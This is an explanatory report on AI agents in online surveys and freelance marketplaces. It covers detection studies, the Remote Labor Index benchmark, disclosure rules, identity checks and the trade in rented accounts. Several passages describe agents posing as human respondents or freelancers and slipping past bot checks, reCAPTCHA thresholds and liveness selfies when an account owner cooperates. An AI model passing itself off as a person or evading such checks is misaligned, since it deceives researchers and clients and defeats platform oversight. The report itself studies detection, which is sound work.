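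### CloudResearch's sightings

Only CloudResearch has reported how many agents it found in a platform's everyday traffic. In late 2025, a week after Westwood's paper on his synthetic respondent appeared, CloudResearch's *The AI Bot Threat to Survey Research* reported "zero confirmed cases" of autonomous agents taking surveys. The company had reviewed 300 million surveys in the previous year and found many inattentive people, duplicate accounts, simple bots and answers pasted from ChatGPT.

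A few months later the company had found some agents. Robinson, in *The Bots Have Arrived*, reports that they made up less than 0.1% of traffic. Most were crude and easy to catch, but "a handful" were expensive, sophisticated systems. If traffic means roughly those 300 million surveys, that would be fewer than 300,000 attempts a year. The company detected these attempts, so they may not have reached any researcher's data.

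A detector that wrongly flags one person in a thousand would produce this many sightings even if there were no agents, and CloudResearch has publicly claimed only that its false-positive rate is below 1%. Robinson writes that the company is confident the cases are real but doesn't explain how it confirmed them. The rise from no sightings to some could also partly reflect better detection. CloudResearch sells fraud detection, and both posts serve that business. The first describes the company's defences as the reason it saw no agents, and the second describes a threat it can already catch.

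Even so, CloudResearch's figure is hard to reconcile with the 10.8% of Connect respondents who failed the university study's tests. Either nearly all of those respondents were people, or the company is missing almost every agent on its platform. The first explanation is much more likely because people can fail the tests in many ways.

PureSpectrum, a marketplace for survey respondents, reports seeing people answer the screening questions themselves and then hand over to an AI tool, sometimes with a visible change of device or location partway through. It says it has never seen AI take a survey from start to finish, and attributes this to AI being unable to pass screening questions. That explanation is doubtful, since Westwood's agent could keep up a consistent persona. A change of device might also mean that someone moved from a phone to a laptop.

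### Why agents may still be rare

Completing one survey is much easier for an agent than sustaining an account on a platform. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish between an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link and one that operates inside a managed panel without human involvement. The second kind has to get an account, build a credible history and avoid patterns that show up only across many studies. Westwood tested the first kind, and Rothschild and colleagues argue that nobody has shown the second kind working at scale.

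Survey fraud also pays poorly. Gordon points out in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that it is profitable only in bulk, while well-run platforms allow one account per person and limit how many studies each participant gets. Anyone caught loses the account and any unpaid earnings. The university researchers also found that enrolment procedures on platforms with low failure rates, such as Prolific, seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once.

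These barriers work best against a fraudster with hundreds of fake accounts. They do less to stop an ordinary participant who has passed an identity check, has years of good history and one day lets a browser agent do a boring survey. Using the agent can be worthwhile for this person even if it earns nothing extra, because it saves effort. Nobody has measured how common this is.

### The dispute over vendor-funded evidence

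Prolific paid for the study that found the fewest agents, and the study relied mostly on Prolific's own product to detect them. Two of its seven authors work for Prolific, and a third used to advise the company. The other four are academics who told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them for their contributions.

Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. He objects to Prolific's financial stake in the result and to the secrecy of its bot check. The secrecy is the more serious problem, because a conflict of interest is a reason to check the result carefully and nobody can do that while the test is secret.

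Gordon has responded by giving Westwood an open invitation to run his agent against Prolific's checks. He and his colleagues also object that Westwood has not released the agent's full code, so nobody can replicate that work independently either. Gordon adds that Westwood never compared the agent's answers with those of real participants, and that some of its answers were recognizably not human. For example, it named nearly 75% of US state capitals correctly, which he considers far above typical human performance.

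Westwood and Samuel Frederick have also published an audit of one platform, which checked typing speed and pasting for signs of AI use. Rothschild and colleagues complain that the audit did not include the questionnaire, the sampling procedure or the analysis. They sent their criticism to PNAS in February 2026 and published it themselves after the journal rejected it in May.

Westwood and Prolific are both asking readers to trust tools they haven't fully disclosed. Westwood has a better reason, since publishing a working survey agent could help fraudsters, but Prolific can make a similar argument about its detector. Testing the agent against the detector would be useful, but it would only show whether Prolific can catch that particular agent, not how many agents are taking surveys.

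The study's comparison of human respondents has more commercial value to Prolific than the agent count does. In the study, panels that recruit their own participants, as Prolific does, gave better data than marketplaces that combine respondents from many suppliers, and this difference was several times larger than any effect of agents or chatbots. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), by Prolific's chief executive, puts the cost of a good respondent at $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces, using a 90% quality threshold. A different threshold or set of quality measures could give a very different ratio.

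The best reason to take the low agent count seriously is that the university study supports it. That study used its own tests, published its data and materials, and found that Prolific participants failed about as often as people tested in person. The independent evidence is much weaker for the other platforms. On Clickworker and the Qualtrics panel, 14 to 20% of respondents failed the university tests, and only a secret check suggests that agents are rare on sites of this kind.

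Outsiders can evaluate a secret tool if they have access to its results. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, did this for Pew Research Center with CloudResearch's screening system, Sentry. He used a survey of 11,114 Americans to compare Sentry with trap questions and with matching people to voter records. He measured whether each method reduced problems such as agreeing with every statement and poor written answers, and how it changed estimates of turnout and vote choice. No single method solved the problem reliably, and matching to voter records increased error because it removed genuine people. The survey dates from November 2024, so it provides little evidence about agents, but the same approach would work for Prolific's check.

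### Measurements since mid-2026

No published count of agents across several platforms appears to use data from after mid-2026. The university study came out in October, but an earlier preprint already had the same range of 6 to 41%. The Prolific-funded study appeared in April. That month, Gordon told Retraction Watch he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

The most recent data come from the survey that Sehgal and colleagues ran on Prolific on 28 July 2026. They asked 504 workers directly whether they had used "ChatGPT or another AI tool" to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 workers took part in a list experiment, which lets people answer without revealing whether they used AI. Each worker saw two short lists of statements and reported only how many on each were true. One of the lists, chosen at random, included the statement about AI.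 If adding that statement raises a list's average count from 1.30 to 1.44, for example, about 14% of workers have used AI.

The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, which was not significantly higher than the estimate from direct questioning. The question doesn't distinguish between letting an agent complete a whole study and asking ChatGPT to explain a word. It also covers a worker's whole time on Prolific, so the estimate doesn't measure how many current responses come from agents.

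Researchers' payment decisions don't reliably show how many agents are at work on a platform. In the chat histories that Sehgal and colleagues examined, researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. Among the assisted submissions with a recorded payment decision, 60 were for studies whose instructions clearly banned AI, and researchers approved all of them. If researchers treat agents' work the same way, a platform could have many agents and very few rejections.

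In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory. They found high-quality data on some platforms but not others. They suggest recruiting broadly for a first study and inviting only the participants who gave good data to the main one. The *Data Quality Hub* builds on their work by letting any researcher submit a platform's results on a common set of checks. It reports attention, signs of AI and duplicate accounts separately, and publishes the definition of each check.

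If enough researchers contribute, the hub could show whether failure rates on a platform are rising, which neither of the 2026 studies can do. But contributors choose which results to submit, and common definitions don't guarantee good cut-offs. The hub passes any response with a reCAPTCHA score of at least 0.5, while the agents in Prolific's pilot averaged 0.69. Prolific used a cut-off of 0.9 to catch nearly all of them.

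## Freelance marketplaces: AI in bids and finished work, and the rules on disclosing it

Clients on freelance marketplaces have no equivalent of the test questions that survey researchers can plant in their questionnaires. They see a proposal, a few messages and eventually a file, and AI could have produced any of them.

If the owner of a small hotel advertises a $200 job to build a booking page for her website, AI can be involved at every stage, from the first bid to the last message. There is good evidence on how AI has affected proposals and how well agents complete whole projects, but almost none on how often agents do so secretly.

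### Bids that arrive within minutes

A freelancer can use AI to bid on a job before seeing the advert. An autobidder (a program that sends proposals automatically) can use an LLM to mention details from the advert, such as a hotel and its booking page, instead of pasting in a template. Il Post reports that these programs have made the marketplaces more competitive and pushed prices down.

Employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to the economist Anaïs Galdin, quoted in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* That speed doesn't prove the bids are automated, because the site has a very large number of users and many of them presumably keep a standard text ready. Nobody appears to have published the share of bids that autobidders send. But the volume does explain why clients read so little, since reading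 60 proposals at one minute each takes an hour, which is a long time for a $200 job.

Upwork bans automated bidding without permission. Its definition of a bot includes any script, browser extension or outside service that automatically sends requests to the site, collects data from it, or acts faster or more often than a person could. A freelancer who wants to automate a task can apply for an API key, a credential that lets a program exchange data with the site directly, and Upwork then reviews the account and the stated purpose. Even key holders may not spam clients with proposals. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent block.

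These rules cover how a proposal reaches the site, not who wrote it. Under this definition, a freelancer who has ChatGPT write 50 proposals and pastes them in by hand is not using a bot, but one whose browser extension refreshes the job list every minute may be, even if she writes every word herself. Upwork lists auto-refresh tools, page monitors and macro recorders among the extensions that can trigger its checks, and it makes no exceptions for productivity tools. A browser agent that bids at a human pace would also be banned unless it used a route Upwork had authorised, because it still sends requests automatically.

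### Whether a tailored proposal still means anything

Before LLMs, writing a proposal for a particular job took time, and some people needed more of it than others. A developer who had built several booking pages might need ten minutes to explain how she would prevent double bookings, while one who had never built any might need an hour to sound convincing. With 59 competitors and little chance of winning, the second developer would send something generic instead. The client could therefore learn about ability from the proposal even if she didn't care about prose. Economists call this a costly signal, an idea that goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work.

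*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested whether LLMs had destroyed this signal. The study covered coding jobs on Freelancer.com with bids between $30 and $250. It used an LLM to score how closely each proposal fitted its advert, and click records to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before LLMs became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once LLMs were common, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion.

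Comparing two periods can mislead because the jobs and workers may also have changed. Better evidence for the explanation comes from a proposal-writing tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023. The researchers could identify the tool's proposals from click records instead of guessing with a text classifier. Among those proposals, workers tended to have spent less effort on the more tailored ones, the opposite of what a costly signal requires.

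Galdin and Silbert estimated each worker's ability from data that predate LLMs, then simulated the same market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is partly because abler workers tend to have somewhat higher costs, and without proposals they have to compete mainly on price. Reviews and other visible characteristics do little to help employers identify abler workers, because they explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Average wages fall by 5%. Workers are worse off, while employers end up about as well off as before because they pay less for worse work.

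This estimates only the effect of losing the signal, and no one has observed the shift in hiring. The model leaves out the possibility that LLMs also make weak programmers better at the job. It also assumes that proposals become completely uninformative and that employers find no substitute, such as a short paid trial.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines how the same Freelancer.com tool affected workers. Those with access to it wrote more closely tailored letters and were more likely to hear back, and the letters of weaker writers improved most. The two papers are compatible because a better letter helps an individual worker as long as employers trust letters, but that trust declines as more people use the tool.

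*Labor market signals* (2026), a study of ordinary job applications, found by contrast that LLMs did not lead to more interview invitations. They improved the letters, again mostly those of weaker applicants, but recruiters invited no more of them because the improvement was concentrated in standardised passages that recruiters care less about. A freelance proposal is short and may have few such passages, which could explain why the results differ.

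A proposal that names a hotel owner's business and accurately describes her problem is now weak evidence that the writer has understood the business or the problem.

### Interviews and later messages

The marketplaces supply much of this AI themselves. Upwork's assistant, Uma, drafts proposals for freelancers. For clients, it writes job posts, reviews proposals, conducts instant interviews and summarises video meetings, according to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that tracks platform work. Uma could therefore write the hotel's job post, draft a developer's proposal and then assess that proposal for the owner. This would break no rules, but the owner would learn very little about the developer.

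In a written interview, a freelancer can paste the client's question into a chatbot as easily as a survey participant can. There seems to be no published measure of how often this happens. A video call makes it harder, but a freelancer can still read answers from a second screen. Upwork forbids clients and freelancers to communicate outside the site before a contract starts. The rule protects Upwork's commission, and it should also leave a record on the site of what the freelancer promised.

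Freelancers can keep using AI to write messages after a client hires them. Il Post cites Wharton School research on Upwork, where AI now lets freelancers deal easily with clients whose language they don't speak. Fiverr launched Fiverr Go in February 2025, partly to help its freelancers answer clients with AI. Most clients would probably prefer a clear message to a garbled one, but fluent English in the chat can cause problems later if it leads a client to expect an equally smooth phone call.

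### AI in the work itself

Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reports in *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) that 76% of Fiverr freelancers use AI tools. Like the share of Prolific users who have ever used a chatbot, this figure counts workers, so it doesn't show how many projects contain AI output or how many clients knew about it.

Many clients ask for AI, and on those contracts its use in the finished work is not a sign of deception. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found clients requesting AI in more kinds of work. These jobs seem to be bigger without paying much more per hour. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that AI-related adverts had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than other adverts for similar work in the same month, but offered hourly rates only 1.5% higher.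 Hourly contracts for AI-related work ran to about 41% more hours in their first 90 days.

Clients also replace freelancers openly, by doing small jobs with a chatbot instead of advertising them. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu. The data company Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects in 2025 and found 32% fewer adverts for writing and 20% fewer for translation. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) looks for the same kind of substitution in business spending on labour and AI. None of this evidence can measure how often freelancers secretly have AI do their work, because jobs that clients give to ChatGPT never reach a freelancer.

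### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made a benchmark from real freelance projects, and it is the best evidence on whether an agent could have built the booking page alone.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 per sample. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The researchers narrowed 550 projects to 240, including 3D models, animations, floor plans, audio, data analysis and web applications. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the mean was 28.9 hours and $632.60.

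In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an agent receives a project's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Three trained evaluators compare the result with a professional's version and decide by majority whether it is at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

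| Agent or model | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

The scores for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 come from Scale Labs, and *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the score for Fable 5.2. With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 21% by about five points in either direction, so GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are level, while Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead of both.

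Better models account for only part of the rise. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much more generous set-up for the tests of Fable 5, with up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $150. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The generous set-up is the right one to test for hidden agents, since a freelancer who wanted to pass off an agent's work could arrange something similar.

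Upwork has also tested agents. Its research institute concluded in 2025 that they struggled with real tasks and needed strong human oversight, according to Eurofound. Most of the scores in the table are more recent, though.

### From a benchmark score to a hidden agent

No sound estimate exists of how often an agent completes a freelance job while the client believes that a person did it. An automation rate of 41% doesn't show what share of freelance work agents secretly do. Researchers could produce an estimate by adapting the method that Sehgal and colleagues used on Prolific. They would ask freelancers to donate their AI histories, then match those histories to the freelancers' contracts.

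Until then, the benchmark gives only a rough idea of how well secret replacement would work. Real jobs are harder in some respects than the benchmark's projects, which have complete briefs and don't require talking to the client. The hotel owner may forget to mention that two of her rooms share a bathroom and can't go to separate guests on the same night, and a good developer would ask. Scale Labs has a separate benchmark for whether agents notice missing information and ask the right question. The top score is 79.7, by Meta's Muse Wonder.

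Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on tests like this one wouldn't imply that AI can take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI also tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

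In another respect the benchmark is harder than real life, because its evaluators can compare the work with a professional's version of the same project. A client has no such version and may accept a page that an evaluator would have failed.

The average score also covers large differences between kinds of work. The earliest successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertising images, report writing and data retrieval. In the Center for AI Safety's tests, long projects were no harder for agents than short ones. A freelancer who secretly relied on an agent could take only the kinds of job it does well. Taking every kind would soon lead to bad reviews, which stay on the profile, because at a 41.3% success rate the chance of satisfying five clients in a row is about 1%.

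Running an agent unattended has become economically plausible within months. If each attempt had used the full $150 budget, Fable 5 would have cost about $950 per acceptable project, more than the average price of the projects. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, the cost would be about $363, below the average price but above the median of $200. Both figures are upper limits, since most attempts finish under budget. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announced a price cut for the newer model.

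Even the best agent fails more than half of these projects, so for now a freelancer who checks and repairs AI output has a large advantage over one who forwards it unread. My guess is that most hidden AI work on these sites comes from people using AI as a tool, and that unattended agents are confined to a few kinds of job.

### What Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com allow

Upwork first set out its position on AI in April 2023. According to its *Trust and Safety AI Update* (2023), Upwork's optional contract terms let freelancers use any tool, including generative AI, unless the client expressly restricts it. Using AI to "substantially bolster" a proposal or work counted as misrepresentation if the client had restricted it or if it violated someone else's rights. If the client wrote nothing about AI, the freelancer could use it and had no duty to disclose it, although Upwork recommended that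 the two discuss their tools and expectations.

New terms took effect on 10 September 2025. According to Eurofound's summary, freelancers may still use AI but must not misrepresent their work by passing off AI-generated content as their own original work, "particularly" where the contract prohibits AI or the content infringes someone's rights. The word "particularly" suggests that freelancers could break the rule in other ways too.

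Three versions of the hotel job show what may have changed. If the owner bans AI in the contract and the developer uses it anyway, he breaks both the old rule and the new one. If she never mentions AI and he tells her that he wrote every line himself, the new wording clearly covers the lie. If neither of them mentions it, he breaks the new rule only if delivering AI-generated work without saying so counts as passing it off as his own. The more natural reading is that Upwork forbids freelancers to deceive clients but doesn't require them to volunteer that they used AI. The wording is still ambiguous, so a client who cares about AI use should not rely on it.

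Freelancer.com gives freelancers AI tools for writing proposals, and Fiverr gives them AI tools for answering clients, so neither site forbids AI outright. But permission to draft a proposal with AI is little guide to what the buyer of a translation or a logo can expect. On these sites too, the safest course is for buyers to state their terms on AI use in the brief.

"No AI" is a poor contract term because it doesn't specify whether a freelance developer may accept suggestions from a code editor or have a chatbot correct spelling. A useful clause names the uses that matter to the client, such as generating the text on the page, and states whether the freelancer may put the client's files into an outside AI service.

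### Why the finished file seldom settles a dispute

When the booking page arrives, the owner suspects that AI made it, but looking at it won't help her much to find out. Working code looks much the same whether a person or AI wrote it, and the welcome text may be smooth because the developer writes well.

A client who runs hotel website copy through an AI-text detector can't interpret the result, because she has no way of knowing how often the detector wrongly flags human writing of that kind. If she thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of AI, and the detector catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text, a flag raises the chance to 91%. But hotel websites are full of bland, polished prose, and if the detector wrongly flags 10% of human writing like that, a flag raises the chance to only 67%.

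Occasionally the files do show how the work was made. One Remote Labor Index project called for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made by an image generator, along with a crude, malformed 3D model that could not have produced it. A client could see the mismatch only by opening the model.

Marketplaces might not be able to rely on an AI reviewer for this checking, because one built by the Center for AI Safety accepted more work than human evaluators did. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the humans, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. The Center says a proper check requires operating professional software, which the agents themselves do badly. The reviewer was assessing quality, not authorship, but its weakness would matter in any dispute that depended on examining the files.

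Evidence about how the freelancer worked is more useful, and the contract comes first. A clear term on AI use lets the two sides argue about whether he broke it. Otherwise they argue about whether using AI is dishonest, which a marketplace can't settle by examining a web page.

Drafts and version histories show how the work developed. A long passage that appears all at once was pasted in, but that doesn't prove a chatbot wrote it. Source files with layers and earlier versions used to be fairly good evidence of human work on an image or 3D model. They are becoming weaker evidence because the AI agents in the Center for AI Safety's tests worked in ordinary design programs, such as Blender and GIMP, and could leave similar files.

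On hourly contracts, Upwork's time tracker keeps a work diary with periodic screenshots and counts of keyboard and mouse activity. A screenshot of a chatbot writing the hotel's welcome text would be very direct evidence of AI use. The absence of such a screenshot proves less, since the freelancer could have used a chatbot on another computer. The diary is mainly for justifying the hours billed, so it doesn't help with a fixed-price job like this one.

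The owner can also ask the developer to explain the page and change it while she watches. She could ask how it stops two guests from booking the same room, or ask him to add a minimum stay of two nights. This tests whether he understands the work, not whether he wrote it. A developer who used AI and understands the result will pass, but an honest one who depends on a translation tool may struggle. For many clients, testing understanding is still more useful than testing authorship, because they will need somebody to repair the page in six months.

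These kinds of evidence are much stronger together. If the contract bans generated code, the whole page appeared in one paste and the developer can't explain it, the owner has a good case without a detector. If the contract doesn't mention AI, she will usually do better to complain about faults in the work. Either way, she should ask for drafts and a call before she approves the payment, while the developer still has a reason to cooperate.

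### Compulsory disclosure or results alone

Hidden AI use can harm a client in ways that the finished work doesn't reveal. A developer may have pasted customers' names and addresses into a chatbot. In the United States, an AI-generated image may have no copyright protection. A client may discover a security flaw only after making the final payment. A client who buys a translation into a language she can't read can't judge the result at all. Clients can ask about these things, but those who most need protection don't know that they should, which is the best argument for requiring freelancers to disclose AI use unasked.

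The main objection is that nobody can enforce such a rule. Honest freelancers would declare their AI use and might earn less as a result, while others would keep quiet. In *Labor market signals*, recruiters who learned about LLM use placed more value on good letters written by people. If clients react similarly, a label would lower the price of work that carries it and reward anyone who leaves it off. Clients would also learn very little from a broad label. If 76% of freelancers use AI, most profiles would carry the same notice, whether the freelancer had used AI to fix a comma or to generate an entire website.

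If only results matter, a client who receives a working web page at the agreed price has got what she paid for. This argument is convincing for a logo, but much less so for code, translation or other work whose faults appear late.

Marketplaces could avoid much of the trouble with a narrower disclosure rule. They could require freelancers to disclose whether they gave the client's confidential material to an outside AI service, and whether AI generated a substantial part of any work to which the client expects to own the rights. For everything else, the job form could make the client choose whether to allow AI freely, allow it only for assistance, or forbid it. Dishonest freelancers would still lie, but honest ones would know what they had agreed to, and the marketplace would have a specific promise to enforce in a dispute.

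## Identity checks, rented accounts and proof of personhood

A platform can hold someone to a promise about AI only if it knows who made the promise. Most large platforms therefore use identity verification to check that an account belongs to a real, named person. The usual check is fairly good at establishing who registered, but not who does the work afterwards, and people already buy, sell and rent verified accounts.

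### From passport to selfie

Platforms usually leave the check to a specialist company such as Persona, Entrust or Jumio. A typical check has these steps:

1. The worker photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card with a phone, and software examines whether the document looks genuine. The data vendor Mercor rejects a photo of a document displayed on another screen.
2. The worker takes a live selfie. On Mercor this is a short video in which they turn their face left and right. This "liveness check" confirms that the camera is looking at a person and not at a photo or a recording, as Askable, a company that recruits people for paid user research, explains to its participants.
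3. Software compares the selfie with the photo on the document.
4. The platform or its supplier records details such as the phone number, the device and the internet address, which gives a rough location.
5. Some platforms later ask for a new selfie and compare it with the original document.

Denison reports that Prolific's system, supplied by Entrust, has a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000. This rate measures how often the system lets an impostor through, so it doesn't cover someone who passes with their own face and passport and then gives another person their password. A more accurate system wouldn't prevent this, because the check identified the account holder correctly.

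### Who has to pass a check

| Platform | Document and selfie | Later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Compulsory for new participants | New selfie without warning, with one hour to respond |
| CloudResearch Connect | Compulsory before the first survey | Device records used to find duplicate accounts |
| Upwork | Voluntary unless Upwork asks | Periodic or after a warning sign, with seven days to respond |
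| Fiverr | Often required before services appear in the catalogue | On request, with 14 days to respond |
| Outlier (Scale AI) | Compulsory before work | Periodic |
| Mercor | Compulsory before joining a project | Usually repeated with each new offer |
| Handshake AI | Compulsory before the first project | Possible periodic re-verification |

In its transparency report for 2025, Upwork (2026) calls identity verification "opt-in" and says the number of verified freelancers rose by 22%, but doesn't give the number itself. If the total number of freelancers stayed the same, the verified share could have gone from 10% to 12% or from 70% to 85%. Upwork also reports an 82% fall in proposals from "bad-actor" freelancers, but it can count only proposals from those it has identified.

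Upwork may require identity verification from new users, people applying for US-only jobs, and accounts with a possible mismatch or other sign of risk. Anyone who doesn't comply can't send proposals or withdraw earnings. Other freelancers can choose to verify and earn a badge by spending 35 Connects, the tokens they normally use to send proposals. A client therefore can't conclude much from a missing badge, especially since it doesn't appear until the freelancer accepts a first contract.

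Fiverr's rules are less clear. Its page *Verifying your identity as a new freelancer* says that the site requires verification and hides a freelancer's services until it is complete, but also says that new freelancers "may be required" to verify. *Verify your identity* adds that Fiverr doesn't require verification when someone opens an account. It also warns clients that Fiverr "cannot guarantee" that verified freelancers are who they claim to be.

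Data vendors are stricter, perhaps because their contractors often see confidential material. Mercor seems to have tightened its rules, since what looks like an earlier version of its guide, *Complete ID Verification*, told most contractors they would verify only once. Scale AI's privacy policy allows for selfies and identity documents at signup and periodically afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*. Mindrift's *Let’s get real* says the company can't work with freelancers who would rather not verify their identity.

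### A verified account with somebody else at the keyboard

Suppose a woman registers with a data vendor on Monday from her home in Madrid. Her passport is genuine and her face matches it. On Tuesday she lets a man in Nairobi use the account in return for half the earnings. On Wednesday he connects an AI agent to the account and goes out. The vendor's findings from Monday are still correct, but they don't show that an AI agent did Wednesday's work.

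Handshake AI's *Identity verification and account authenticity* forbids this arrangement. The vendor requires that all work be "performed solely by the verified account holder" and can suspend or close accounts for violations. To enforce the rule, it needs evidence of who did the work, which a passport scan from months earlier doesn't provide.

Prolific's unannounced selfie is the strongest recheck among these platforms. A participant who fails it loses access immediately, and one who misses the one-hour deadline has to repeat the joining process, which has more than 50 steps. The check is hard to pass for someone who bought an account, because the seller has no reason to be available. It is easier for someone who rents from an owner living nearby. Upwork allows seven days and Fiverr 14, which gives even a distant renter plenty of time to find the owner.

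Denison argues that an agent can't keep access to an account when it meets an unexpected liveness check. That is true of an agent working alone, but if the account's owner runs it on her own laptop, she can pick up her phone, turn her head left and right, and let the agent carry on. Her device and location records also look normal, because they are hers. CloudResearch acknowledges that agents could work through stolen identities or compromised accounts, which it thinks would be hard to do at scale, but it doesn't discuss owners who cooperate.

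Device and location records are better at finding one person behind many accounts. If 30 accounts share a laptop, the platform has a good reason to investigate. MTurk once told requesters that it checked US workers' identity documents, recorded their devices and network locations, and audited accounts for cloned identities. But the platform seems to have had many "puppet" accounts anyway, with one person running several.

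### The market in accounts for AI training

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* is the most detailed account of how people trade access to data vendors. Reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers followed advertisements in Facebook groups and posed as account owners and buyers. Most of the offers involved Outlier, but the reporters also found accounts advertised for Prolific and other companies.

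For the first test, the reporters invented "Bartolome", a man with a Spanish phone number, and joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man calling himself Felix, with a Kenyan number, asked Bartolome for personal details to open an Outlier account in his name. Felix made his connection appear to come from Spain. Outlier sent a code to the Spanish phone and then asked for a photo of an identity document. The reporters stopped there. Felix said he obtained ten accounts a day this way.

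Bartolome then tried to buy an account. A seller called Rehan offered one for $70 and claimed that it paid $35 an hour. Bartolome paid the $70 and then another $30 that Rehan asked for, but did not pay a further $50 and never got an account. Some of this market is therefore fraud against would-be workers, and there are fewer working accounts than advertisements.

The reporters also posed as "Tudor", a Romanian account owner looking for someone to do the work for 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya replied. One, Victor, said the Canadian owner of his last account had given him 50%. Another, Mugo, said he ran a team. He said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and he didn't know how the company had detected them.

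Pay differences explain most of this trade. Outlier sets rates by country, so the same work earns more on a European or American account. A worker gains from renting whenever

worker's share × rate on the rented account > rate on the worker's own account.

At the $35 an hour that Rehan advertised, Tudor's 40% offer would give the worker $14 and the account owner $21 without the owner doing any work. Anyone whose own account would pay less than $14 an hour has a reason to accept. The incentive is even stronger where a vendor offers no work. Outlier's sister company Remotasks left Kenya in March 2024, which may explain why so many of the people the reporters met were experienced Kenyan workers. A man in India offered Tudor an Indian account for only $25 because it paid so little.

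The investigation is good evidence that people openly offer these deals, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the vendors. The workers supplied screenshots, which are easy to fake, and the reporters never operated a traded account. Most of the people in the story look more like underpaid workers and small-time middlemen than the criminal networks that AlgorithmWatch says run the trade, although one group member did invite Bartolome to join a credit card fraud.

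Other reporting suggests the trade is widespread. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI-training accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it. Accounts for driving and delivery work are also traded. Fortune's *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (2025) describes accounts that let drivers avoid background checks. AlgorithmWatch mentions families who share one account and couriers who lend theirs to friends without papers, sometimes for free.

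Vendors do act against disguised accounts. Ukoh (2026), in *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle*, reports that a surge of new accounts followed after Nigerian TikTok creators published ways around Outlier's country restrictions. Outlier then demanded government identity documents and proof of location, and froze thousands of accounts. Ukoh's article is an opinion piece, so that figure is only a rough guide, but the article is consistent with Mugo's complaint. Both suggest that Outlier catches many disguised accounts, though neither shows how many it misses.

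None of this is direct evidence of AI use. The people who answered Tudor offered their own skills in maths, chemistry and physics. A buyer who receives careful work from Victor still has human feedback data, although it comes from a different person than the vendor thinks. But a rented account gives an AI agent the verified human identity it can't obtain alone, and someone who works on several accounts at once has more reason to use an LLM for some of the work.

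### North Korean IT workers

The best-documented impostors are North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under other people's names to earn money for their government in breach of sanctions. In May 2022 the US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI warned that these workers were winning projects on freelance sites through other people's accounts, some of them bought or rented from their owners.

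Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website called Upworksell, where overseas IT workers could buy or rent accounts in other people's names. Some of his customers were North Korean. When the US Justice Department announced charges against him in May 2024, it alleged that he had managed as many as 871 identities and supplied accounts on three American freelance hiring platforms. He pleaded guilty in November 2025 and received a five-year sentence in February 2026.

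Christina Chapman, a woman in Arizona, helped the same kind of worker appear to be in the United States. Employers sent company laptops to her home, and the workers controlled them from abroad. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, involved 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025, a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

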